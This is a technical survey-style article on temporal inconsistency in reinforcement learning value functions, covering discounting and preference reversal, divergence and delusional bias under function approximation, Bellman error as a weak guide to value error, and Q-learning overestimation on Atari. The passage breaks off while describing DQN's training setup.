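# Temporal inconsistency in learned reinforcement learning value functions

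## Value functions, discounting and what consistency over time means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a numerical reward. Most such programs, called agents, also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead in each situation. Agents use these estimates to choose actions, so it matters whether the estimates are consistent over time. Sometimes the value of a situation is inconsistent with the value of the next one, or with the reward that follows. An agent may also reach a decision point and choose a different option from the one its earlier values favoured. Economists have studied such changes of mind in people since the 1950s, under the names time inconsistency and dynamic inconsistency. In a learning program, it is often hard to tell whether such a change is time inconsistency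 or the result of inaccurate predictions.

### States, returns and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes the problem as a loop. At each time step the agent is in some state, which is the information it has about its situation. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy.

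The agent aims for a large return, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less. The standard weighting uses a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The reward for the next action counts in full, the following one is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0, only the first of these rewards counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as ten steps without discounting. People therefore call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, though rewards beyond it still count a little.

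The value of a state, V, is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards. The value of an action in a state, Q, is the return it can expect if it takes that action there. Both depend on what the agent does afterwards, so every value is based on an assumption about the agent's future behaviour.

A table can store the value function for a small problem. Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe player that keeps one number for every board position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many to visit, so Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s used a neural network to estimate values for positions it had never encountered. Training such a network on one position changes its estimates for many others, so an error in one estimate can spread to the rest.

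### The Bellman equation on a three-state chain

In a simple example, an agent always passes through three states, A, B and C, in that order. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 1, moving from B to C gives 0, and leaving C gives 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 from C, 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 from B, and 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1 from A.

There is a shorter route to that last number: add the reward for leaving A to 0.9 times the value of B, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 again. It works because the return from any moment is the next reward plus γ times the return from the moment after. Written as a rule for values, with r for the next reward and s′ for the next state, this is the Bellman equation:

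V(s) = the expected value of r + γV(s′)

Sutton and Barto call the Bellman equation a "consistency condition". For a fixed policy and a γ below 1, only the policy's true values satisfy it at every state. The Bellman error at a state is the amount by which a learned value function violates the equation.

If the agent can also leave B at once and collect 8, leaving has a value of 8 and going on has a value of 9. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value, so it goes on. It compares only the values of the available actions, but it makes the best long-run choice here because the 9 already accounts for the 10 that lies two moves away. The policy does no planning beyond this comparison, so it cannot correct for errors in the values.

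An agent has to learn its values from experience. It could wait until an episode ends and average the returns it saw. The more common method is to adjust V(s) after every single step, moving it part of the way towards r + γV(s′). That target contains another estimate, V(s′), and updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping; such methods, in Sutton and Barto's phrase, "learn a guess from a guess". Suppose all three values start at 0, the agent always goes on from B, and each update covers half the gap:

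| Passes through the chain | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| True values | 9.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The 10 at the end has no effect on A until the third pass. Until then, the values are inconsistent with each other. After one pass, for example, B is valued at 0 although C, one zero-reward step away, is valued at 5. Inaccurate values can also lead to a worse choice. After three passes, the estimated value of going on from B is 0.9 × 8.75, or about 7.9, so an agent that knew of the 8 would take it. One more visit to C raises the estimate to 8.4, and the agent would then go on. Its choice changes only because it has learned something. With a table and a fixed policy, updates of this sort provably converge to the true values if the step size shrinks in the right way.

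### Six after five steps, or ten after seven

An agent with γ = 0.9 can choose between a reward of 6 after five steps and a reward of 10 after seven. It prefers the 10, because the discounted values are 6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.54 and 10 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 4.78. Five steps later, the 6 is available immediately and the 10 is two steps away, so the agent still prefers the 10, which is now worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1.

Exponential discounting weights a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. Hyperbolic discounting instead uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later, and k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1, the reward of 6 at step five is worth 6/6 = 1.0 at the start and the reward of 10 at step seven is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so this agent also begins by preferring the 10. At step five, the 6 is worth 6 and the 10 is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so the agent now prefers the 6.

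| Steps gone by | 6, exponential | 10, exponential | 6, hyperbolic | 10, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.54 | 4.78 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4.86 | 6.56 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5.40 | 7.29 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 8.10 | 6.00 | 3.33 |

The hyperbolic agent is indifferent at step three and prefers the reward of 6 from then on, although neither reward has changed in size or date. When the ranking of two dated rewards flips only because time has passed, the change is called a preference reversal.

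The cause is how much each step of delay reduces a reward's weight. Under exponential discounting, each step multiplies the weight by γ, so the two steps between the 6 and the 10 always multiply it by 0.81, whether they are near or far. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the factor for one step is 1/2 when the step is the next one and 10/11 when it is nine steps away. The two extra steps therefore reduce the weight of the 10 by a quarter when viewed from the start, but by two thirds when viewed from step five.

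*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly hyperbolically. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Hyperbolic weights also violate the Bellman equation. Between steps four and five, the value of the reward of 6 rises from 3 to 6, while the value of the reward of 10 rises from 2.5 to 3.33. The value at step four is therefore 0.5 times the later value for the first reward and 0.75 times for the second, so no single γ fits both. An agent that learns by ordinary bootstrapping with one discount factor cannot represent these preferences, so researchers who want them have turned to agents with several discount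 factors.

### Changing one's mind without learning anything

The economist Robert Strotz began the study of consistency over time with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955). He imagined a person who plans how to spend a fixed stock of wealth over time and picks the plan that looks best today. He found that a person who is free to reconsider later will generally not keep to the plan, even if every expectation about the future comes true.

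Strotz distinguished the weight a person gives to a particular date from the weight they give to its nearness. I may give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is my birthday. As the day approaches, the weight due to nearness grows, while the weight due to the birthday stays the same. Strotz wrote the worth of a plan, seen from date τ, as the sum over all dates t of λ(t − τ) × u(t), where u is the satisfaction to be had at date t and λ is a discount that depends only on the distance between t and τ. As τ moves forward, u stays fixed and λ shifts with the present. The person drops yesterday's plan, even though their tastes and knowledge are the same, "because to-day he is a different person with a new discount function". The one exception, which Strotz called the harmony case, is discounting at a constant rate. The relative importance of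 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957, and the person confirms the old plan on looking at it again.

So the hyperbolic curve produces the reversal only if the agent restarts it at every step. If the agent in the 6-or-10 example instead keeps weighting everything from step zero, its weights at step five are still 1/6 and 1/8, so it still scores the rewards at 1.0 and 1.25 and waits for the 10. Moghimi and colleagues build agents of this type. They call a policy time consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later decision. To achieve this, their agents' policies must depend on elapsed time as well as on the state.

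Economists distinguish three properties of preferences over time. Preferences are stationary if delaying two rewards equally never changes how the agent ranks them from a fixed moment. They are time invariant if the agent applies the same rule at every moment, measuring delays from that moment. They are time consistent if the agent's ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as time passes. Any two of these properties imply the third (Millner and Heal, 2018). A hyperbolic agent that restarts its discount curve at every step is time invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be time consistent. If it instead always measures delays from step zero, it is time consistent but not time invariant.

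Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, measured stationarity and time consistency separately in experiments. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, and only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. The shape of a person's discount curve at one moment is therefore weak evidence of what they will do later, and I see no reason to expect it to be better evidence for programs.

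Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 argument by Sozou, treat a discount as the chance of surviving to collect the reward. A γ of 0.9 then corresponds to a known 10% risk, at each step, of not surviving. If the agent does not know the risk and spreads its belief over possible rates in a particular way, its chance of lasting t steps is exactly 1/(1 + kt). But an agent that has survived five steps has learned that the risk is probably low. With k = 1, its chance of lasting two more is 6/8, so waiting for the 10 is worth 7.5, which is more than 6, and it keeps waiting. It would switch to the 6 only if it returned to its starting belief and ignored the evidence of its own survival.

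An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, without new information, it acts differently in a situation from how it earlier preferred to act there. Lattimore and Hutter make this precise. The discount weights an agent uses at a given time determine a best policy, which specifies what to do after each history of actions, observations and rewards. The discounting is time consistent if the weights used at different times give the same action after every such history in every environment. Because the comparison holds the history fixed, an agent that plans to take the side road if it rains does not break its plan by taking that road when it rains.

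Discounting is only one source of time inconsistency. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, list others, including objectives that trade off the average outcome against its variance and attitudes to risk that depend on the current state.

Ordinary revisions to a forecast can look like temporal inconsistency. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Rain raises the estimate to 40 minutes, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck brings it back to 40, and the trip takes 43. Each revision is reasonable because it reflects something the driver has just learned. The Bellman equation allows for such revisions because it concerns the expected next value. A single surprising step is therefore compatible with zero Bellman error, provided that good and bad surprises balance out on average.

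Misestimation is a different problem. The half-trained agent took the 8 at B because its value estimate for C was wrong, even though it discounted delayed rewards the same way as before.

### Three questions to put to an agent

Three questions help to keep these possibilities apart:

- Do the values agree with each other across a step?
- Do the values agree with the returns?
- Do later choices agree with earlier preferences?

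The Bellman equation describes agreement across a step, which one can check locally, one state and its successors at a time. Checking agreement with the returns takes longer, because one has to run the agent and add up the rewards. Values can satisfy the Bellman equation at most states and still be far from the returns. Suppose the agent in the chain has learned V(C) = 5, V(B) = 4.5 and V(A) = 5.05. The values of A and B fit their successors, since 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. Only C breaks the Bellman equation, by 5. Yet all three values are far too low. A has no Bellman error but falls short of its true value by 4.05, which is the error at C discounted over two steps (0.81 × 5). In general, if the values stay fixed during an episode, the gap between the return and the value at the start equals the discounted sum of the one-step errors, so many small errors of the same sign can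 add up to a large one.

Values that are perfectly consistent across every step are guaranteed to match the expected returns, but only for the policy and discount factor in the Bellman equation. They can therefore be exactly right for a policy that the agent does not follow.

Whether later choices agree with earlier preferences is the hardest of these to settle. Strotz's consumer plans a full schedule of spending, which we can compare with what the consumer later does. An agent with a value function stores no schedule. If its values are fixed and it acts greedily, its policy is stationary, so it always takes the same action in the same state. At the fork where the 6 is available now and the 10 is two steps away, it will either take the 6 on every visit or wait on every visit, so an observer there will never see its choice change.

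The earlier preference can only come from the future behavior that the agent's values assume. Suppose that five steps before the fork, the agent values walking on at 4.78. With γ = 0.9, that is the discounted value of the 10. If the estimate assumed that the agent would take the 6, it would be 3.54. The value of 4.78 therefore assumes that the agent will wait, though no line of the program states this plan.

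Such a plan can affect behaviour. If an exit at the start gives an immediate reward of 4, the agent passes it by because it values the later 10 at 4.78. If it then takes the 6 at the fork, it has turned down 4 for something worth 3.54 by its own weights at the start. Each choice is greedy, and neither looks odd alone. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can do the same when the exit gives a reward of 1.1. It continues towards the 10, worth 1.25 from the start, and ends up with the 6, worth 1.0.

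The two agents behave alike for different reasons. The agent with γ = 0.9 must have an inaccurate value estimate. For example, it may have seldom waited at the fork and so estimate the value of waiting there at 5 instead of the true 8.1, while its estimate of 4.78 at the start is left over from earlier training. With the correct estimate at the fork, it would wait. The hyperbolic agent can have every reward and its timing right and still take the reward of 6, because at the fork it measures delays from a new starting point. One can therefore check a suspected case by asking whether the inconsistency would remain if all the estimates were exact. This test applies Strotz's condition that a person's expectations come true to a machine whose expectations are often wrong.

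## A Q-learner whose values assume actions it will not take

Function approximation computes the values of all states from one set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The function can be a neural network or a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a state. Because states share weights, updating one value can also change the value it was being moved toward.

### One weight for two states

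Suppose an agent with a single weight, w, values one state at w and the next at 2w. The first state always leads to the second and there is never any reward, so both true values are zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman equation for the first state is w = 0.9 × 2w, which only w = 0 satisfies.

Suppose w starts at 10, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, so each update moves the first state's value a tenth of the way to its target. The target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 8 above the current value, so the update raises w to 10.8. This also raises the second state's value to 21.6 and the target to 19.44, so the gap grows from 8 to 8.64. Each further update on this transition multiplies w by 1.08. After a hundred updates, w is about 22,000.

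The example comes from a 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) points out that these updates push w away from zero whenever γ is above one half. But whether w keeps growing depends on which states the agent updates. If the second state leads back to itself, its value is 2w and its target is 1.8w, so an update there shrinks w by 4%. One update at each state would still leave w larger, because 1.08 × 0.96 is above 1. An agent that learned from its own path, however, would update the second state many times for each update at the first, and w would shrink to zero.

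The runaway growth therefore requires shared weights, bootstrapping and off-policy data, in which states appear at different rates than they would under the evaluated policy. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

Q-learning is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, and with a function approximator it combines approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. It moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. This target assumes a greedy choice at s′ even if the agent was exploring and took a different action. Q-learning provably converges to the values of the best policy when it stores those values in a table. With function approximation, the field generally lacks results on convergence or even stability for Q-learning and similar practical methods, as Hanna told students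 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2025.

Large neural networks seem to behave better than the two-state example suggests. Van Hasselt and his co-workers trained Q-learning agents on 57 Atari games under 336 combinations of settings. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Estimates passed that limit in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. They often climbed above a million, but they never grew without bound, and they usually came back below 100. If the agent in the two-state example has a second adjustable weight, its values also shoot up at first and then settle at zero.

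Less bootstrapping also helped. 94% of the plain Q-learning runs passed the limit when the target contained one real reward before the next estimate, compared with 21% when it contained ten. Runs with impossible values mostly played worse, but a few with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the values still ranking the actions roughly correctly.

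### A plan that the features cannot express

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes a fault that is harder to notice than divergence, because it can occur while learning is stable and every value looks plausible.

The example has four states, and each episode starts in state 1. In every state the agent can stop or continue. Continuing moves the agent from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, then to state 4. Continuing from state 4 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4 instead of ending the episode. Rewards are not discounted, so the best plan is to continue four times for a total reward of 2.

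The agent computes all eight action values from two weights, x and y:

| State and action | Formula | x = −2, y = 0.5 | x = −0.235, y = 0.279 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stop | y | 0.5 | 0.279 |
| 1, continue | 0.8x | −1.6 | −0.188 |
| 2, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, continue | 0.8x | −1.6 | −0.188 |
| 3, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, continue | −x | 2 | 0.235 |
| 4, stop | y | 0.5 | 0.279 |
| 4, continue | −x | 2 | 0.235 |

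A greedy agent continues at state 2 only if x is positive, and at state 3 only if x is negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the agent cannot continue through the whole chain. The best policy it can express is to stop at state 1 and, if chance moves it to state 4, to continue there. The weights in the third column produce this policy, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

If the agent explores by taking the non-greedy action half the time, Q-learning ends up with the weights in the last column instead. With these weights, stopping at state 4 has a value of 0.279 and continuing has a value of 0.235, so the agent stops and forgoes the reward of 2. Its policy is worth 0.3.

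The problem comes from the update for continuing at state 2. While x is negative, the highest-valued action at state 3 is to continue, with a value of −x, so the update moves 0.8x towards −x. It can do this only by raising x, which lowers the value of continuing at states 3 and 4. Meanwhile, the reward of 2 at state 4 pulls x down towards −2, and the weights settle at a compromise. The update at state 2 assumes that the agent continues at both states 2 and 3, which no greedy policy can do with these features. Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias, meaning that an update uses a value that depends on a combination of choices no expressible greedy policy makes.

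They checked the diagnosis by changing only that update. Stopping at state 3, which is compatible with having continued at state 2, has a value of 0. If the update passes back this 0, Q-learning settles at x ≈ −0.308 and y ≈ 0.282. Most of the approximation error remains, since the agent still values the reward of 2 at only 0.308. But that is more than 0.282, so the agent correctly continues at state 4, and its policy is worth the full 0.5.

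The false assumption is easier to see if the agent trains on batches from state 4, then 3, then 2, then 1. Lu and colleagues note that it then ends up valuing the first step at what the impossible policy would earn. Suppose it fits each batch exactly. The state 4 batch sets x to −2, and the state 3 batch leaves it there. State 2 then has a target of 2, which requires x = 2.5, and the state 1 batch gives continuing from the start a value of 2 as well. The agent therefore passes up the 0.3 at the start. It continues again at state 2, but at state 3 continuing has a value of −2.5, so it stops and collects nothing. A second round of training would begin by moving x back to −2.

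More data does not fix this, because no setting of the weights can express the missing policy. A bigger network can express more policies, but Lu and colleagues show that any approximator of fixed size rules out some combination of choices. Whether the excluded combinations matter for a network with millions of weights is an empirical question.

The same bias can make a far-sighted learner do worse than a short-sighted one. In another of their examples, the agent makes two moves, and its features allow it only to go up both times or down both times. Going up first gives a reward of 0.9, followed by 1 for going up again or 1.2 for going down. Going down first gives 1, and either second move then gives another 1. Going up twice therefore yields 1.9 in total, and going down twice yields 2. Q-learning without discounting counts the 1.2 towards the value of going up first, although the agent cannot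 collect it, and so settles on going up. With γ = 0, it ignores the second move and settles on going down, which also has the higher undiscounted total. Double Q-learning, a standard correction for the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, makes no difference here because nothing in this task is noisy.

Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in four Atari games by training with effective horizons from 20 to 100 steps. In Space Invaders, an agent trained with a horizon of 30 earned about 30% more undiscounted reward than one with a horizon of 90. The result fits their explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of delusional bias, because a lower γ also weakens bootstrapping.

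### Exact values on the road taken

This kind of failure can occur without bootstrapping. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) construct a case in which the agent learns from complete returns and still ends up with the worst policy available.

The agent starts at A and goes either left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. The left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. The right path gives rewards of −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The approximator assigns one shared value to B and E and another to C and D.

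Suppose the agent starts by always going right. It visits C and E and learns their exact values, 2 and 3. B shares its value with E, so B also gets 3, and the greedy policy switches to the left. There the agent learns the exact values of B and D, 0 and −1. C shares its value with D, so C also gets −1, which makes going left look better, and the agent never leaves that path. Its values are correct in every state it visits, with no Bellman error. The only wrong value that affects its choice is C's, which it no longer visits.

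If the left path gives rewards of −1 and then 1 instead, the agent never settles on one path. After each round of learning, the path it did not take looks better, so it switches. The agent keeps to a single path within each round and switches only after its values are retrained, so its preference is not continually reversing, though an observer might think it is.

According to Young and Sutton, the problem arises because learning makes values accurate where the current policy goes, but the greedy step compares them with values from places the policy seldom or never reaches. They regard delusional bias as closely related, since in both cases a change of policy undermines the values that led to it.

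### Recording what each value assumes

Lu and colleagues propose storing several values for each action, each with the choices it depends on. In the four-state example, continuing at state 3 has a value of 2 if the agent also continues at state 4, and 0 if it stops there. Before passing these values back to state 2, the algorithm checks whether any weights allow the agent to continue at both 2 and 3. None do, so it deletes those entries and keeps only a value of 0 for continuing at 2 and stopping at 3. At state 1, the options are 0.5 for stopping and later continuing at state 4, 0.3 for stopping at both, and 0 for continuing, so the algorithm picks the first.

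Lu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best expressible policy. They also tested it on small grids with a reward of 10 in the corner opposite the start and rewards of 1 and 2 in the other two corners. The 4 × 4 grid was a severe test because the agent had only four random features to describe 64 combinations of state and action. The ordinary methods produced policies with zero value in 9 of 10 runs on that grid, and in all 10 runs on a 5 × 5 grid with five features. The new method came close to the best policy possible with the same features.

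However, the method does not scale. With linear features, the check means solving a set of linear inequalities, but for neural networks it is NP-hard, so no efficient general procedure is known. The method also keeps its values in a table and uses the approximator only to decide which policies are possible.

In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) replaced the strict check with a penalty that can be used to train a neural network. If a training target assumed a certain action in the next state, the penalty grows with the amount by which the values of other actions there exceed that action's value. They first added the penalty alone to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network Q-learner for Atari games, and to its double Q-learning variant. With one fixed penalty strength, each beat its unpenalised version in 11 of 19 games. With the best of five strengths chosen for each game, the counts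 rose to 16 and 17, but choosing the best of five would improve almost any method's results.

The full version of ConQUR also keeps up to 16 candidate networks based on different assumptions about future actions. Su and colleagues took networks that had already trained on 200 million frames of play, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 4 million more frames. Scores rose by an average of 189% across 59 games. A few games account for much of this increase. In Venture, for example, the score rose about 35-fold.

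A fairer comparison gives ordinary DQN 16 candidates and the same extra training, without the penalty. Against this baseline, ConQUR scored at least 10% higher in 16 games and 1–10% higher in 19. The two were within 1% in 16 games, and ConQUR was more than 1% worse in 8. Most of the headline gain therefore seems to come from further training and choosing among candidates. Su and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence that delusional bias affects DQN in practice. That is plausible, but the penalty might also help simply by stabilizing training.

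*Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) addresses the mismatch by holding the values fixed and searching for a policy under which they satisfy the Bellman equation. Q-learning would instead act greedily on those values.

### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

The Bellman error can be measured without knowing the true values, but it is an unreliable guide to such faults. In the four-state example, choosing the weights with the smaller maximum Bellman error would mean choosing the worse policy. Under the weights for the policy worth 0.5, continuing at state 2 has a value of −1.6 and a Q-learning target of 2, a Bellman error of 3.6. Under the weights for the policy worth 0.3, the largest Bellman error is about 1.8, at state 4. A standard theorem limits how much a greedy policy can lose, but the limit is 2/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error,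 or 200 times that error at γ = 0.99.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, study the simpler task of estimating values for a fixed policy. There, the Bellman error at each step equals the value error now minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. If every value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. The agent would make exactly the same choices as with the true values, because all the actions have moved up together. (This assumes a task that never ends. At the last step of an episode there is no later value to cancel the error, so the full 100 would show.)

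Suppose instead that the values along a path are alternately 1 too high and 1 too low. The Bellman error is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 at every step, about twice as large as before, although the value errors are a hundred times smaller. If one action's value is 1 too high and a competing action's is 1 too low, the agent may still choose the wrong one when their true values differ by less than 2. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

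Gaps in the data make the problem worse. Suppose there are no rewards, so every true value is zero, and the data contain only one step, from one state to another. With a discount factor of 0.99, values of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on that step. Only data on what follows the second state could reveal the error.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how far this matters on five simulated robot tasks, using three ways to learn the values of an expert policy. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the values on both sides of the equation to shrink the Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed while it adjusts the current value, and then refreshes the target. The Monte Carlo method ignores the Bellman equation and fits the observed returns. These were the average errors on a single run of 1,000 steps in HalfCheetah, a running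 task, with no steps missing from the data:

| Method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The ranking by Bellman error is the exact reverse of the ranking by value error. The rankings were also reversed in the hopping task, but they agreed in the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot. So one cannot tell which method produced better values by comparing their Bellman errors.

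The contrast was sharper when the data came from a noisier policy than the one under evaluation. On HalfCheetah data with a noise level of 0.2, direct minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.70, but its values were off by 47% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of about 2,442 and was off by 12%. Fitted Q-evaluation also had the lower value error on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. Direct minimisation can satisfy the Bellman equation by changing the value of a next state from which the data contain no further transitions, without learning anything about the returns.

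The Bellman error is a better indicator of value error under narrower conditions. Fujimoto and colleagues also compared value functions that were all trained by directly minimising the Bellman error, using data from the evaluated policy. The correlation between Bellman error and value error then ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across tasks. On slightly noisy data, the correlation was negative in all five tasks.

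### A wrong forecast of the agent's own behaviour

The agent that trained on states 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn behaves much like a naive planner with hyperbolic discounting. At the start, it gives up 0.3 for a reward that it can reach only by continuing at state 3. Its value at the start is based on continuing at that state, but when it gets there it stops. The agent has learned the reward of 2 correctly, and its error is about its own later action. Ordinary misestimation often concerns the environment instead, such as the size of a reward.

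The two agents stop for different reasons. The hyperbolic planner stops because the weights it gives to rewards change as time passes. The Q-learner gives each reward the same weight from state 1 as from state 3. It stops because the value of x that makes continuing look good at state 2 makes continuing look bad at state 3.

With exact values for every state and action, the Q-learner would continue four times and collect 2. If it were limited to the policies its features can express, exact values for each of those policies would lead it to the one worth 0.5, and it would have no reason to depart from it. By the test of exact estimates, then, this agent estimates values poorly but has consistent time preferences. The half-trained agent in the three-state chain needed only one more visit to C to choose correctly, whereas the Q-learner that settles on the policy worth 0.3 can collect experience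 indefinitely without improving. It also never visibly reverses its choice, since it stops at state 1 and would stop at state 4 too if chance carried it there.

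## Deep Q-networks on Atari: predicted against actual returns

Q-learning tends to overestimate values, even when the network can express a good policy. This differs from delusional bias, which arises when no setting of the weights can express the policy that the values are based on. Researchers have measured the overestimation on Atari games by letting an agent play and comparing its predicted returns with the returns it received. Unlike the Bellman error, this comparison measures the value error directly.

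### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is 1 unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), also takes the maximum of estimated values.

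Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the excess can be for n actions with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. If all the actions have the same true value, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. If some actions are better than others, the excess is smaller, and it vanishes once the error ranges of the best and second-best actions no longer overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected the excess to be close to this maximum in navigation, where many moves lead to equally good places, and close to zero in games with few good moves.

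If ten actions are equally good and their value estimates have independent errors uniform on [−1, 1], the largest error is below x only when all ten are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)¹⁰. The largest error therefore averages 9/11, or about 0.82, which is 10/11 of the way from −1 to 1. With two actions, the average would be 1/3.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound on how much the highest action-value estimate exceeds the true value, whatever the source of the errors. If all m actions in a state have the same true value, the estimation errors sum to zero, and their mean square is C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1/3, the mean square of an error uniform on [−1, 1], the bound is about 0.19. The excess is usually larger, and equals the bound only when nine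 estimates are about 0.19 too high and the tenth is about 1.73 too low.

They also showed the bias in an example with no randomness. In each state, ten actions had the same true value, and a separate polynomial estimated each action's value from exact samples. The polynomials had errors in different places, so the highest of the ten estimates exceeded the true value almost everywhere. Polynomials flexible enough to pass through every sample overestimated more, because their errors between samples were larger. A bigger network therefore won't necessarily reduce the bias. More data reduces it when a table stores the values, but slowly. For a small problem with noisy rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the overestimate shrinks no faster than 1/√n over n episodes.

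The standard remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and take its value from another. In the two-action example, a second, independent set of estimates gives the chosen action an average value of 0, which is correct. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced this method and showed that it can underestimate values instead. If one action is truly better, noise will sometimes make the agent choose the worse one, and an unbiased estimate of that action's value is, on average, below the true maximum.

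### How bootstrapping passes the excess backwards

An inflated target raises the value of the current state, which then forms part of the target for the state before it. If every update adds the same error c before discounting, the excess k steps before the end is c(γ + γ² + ... + γᵏ). With c = 9/11 and γ = 0.99, it grows like this:

| Steps before the end | Excess in the value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
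| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 51 |
| No limit | 81 |

This is a worst case, since it requires ten equally good actions at every step, but much smaller errors can also cause harm. Suppose entering a goal gives a reward of 1, c is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. The move into the goal has a value of 1. The move before it should have a value of 0.95, but gets 0.95 × (1 + 0.1) = 1.045. Stepping back from the last state before the goal then gets a value of 0.95 × (1.045 + 0.1), or about 1.09, so the agent prefers stepping back to entering the goal. Thrun and Schwartz show that values along the path stop rising towards the goal once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.91 here. In their simulated robot task, their best learning method failed completely when γ reached 0.98.

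Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how value errors, positive or negative, build up over long tasks in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. Their agent had to learn a combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states, each with one correct action and one wrong action that sent the agent back to the start. One DQN bootstrapped after every step and another after every 64 steps. The optimal values were the same for both, but the one-step DQN had larger value errors, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer.

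The lock task had no discounting. With a discount, the build-up levels off at about the effective horizon, according to *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026). Using more real rewards in each target can make the targets too low, because those rewards may come from worse actions than the policy under evaluation would take.

### DQN's estimates and its returns

DQN keeps two copies of its network. The online network learns continually, while the target network, which is used to compute the training targets, stays fixed between periodic updates. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver copied the online network into the target network every 10,000 steps. They trained on each game for 50 million steps with γ = 0.99 and clipped each reward to between −1 and 1.

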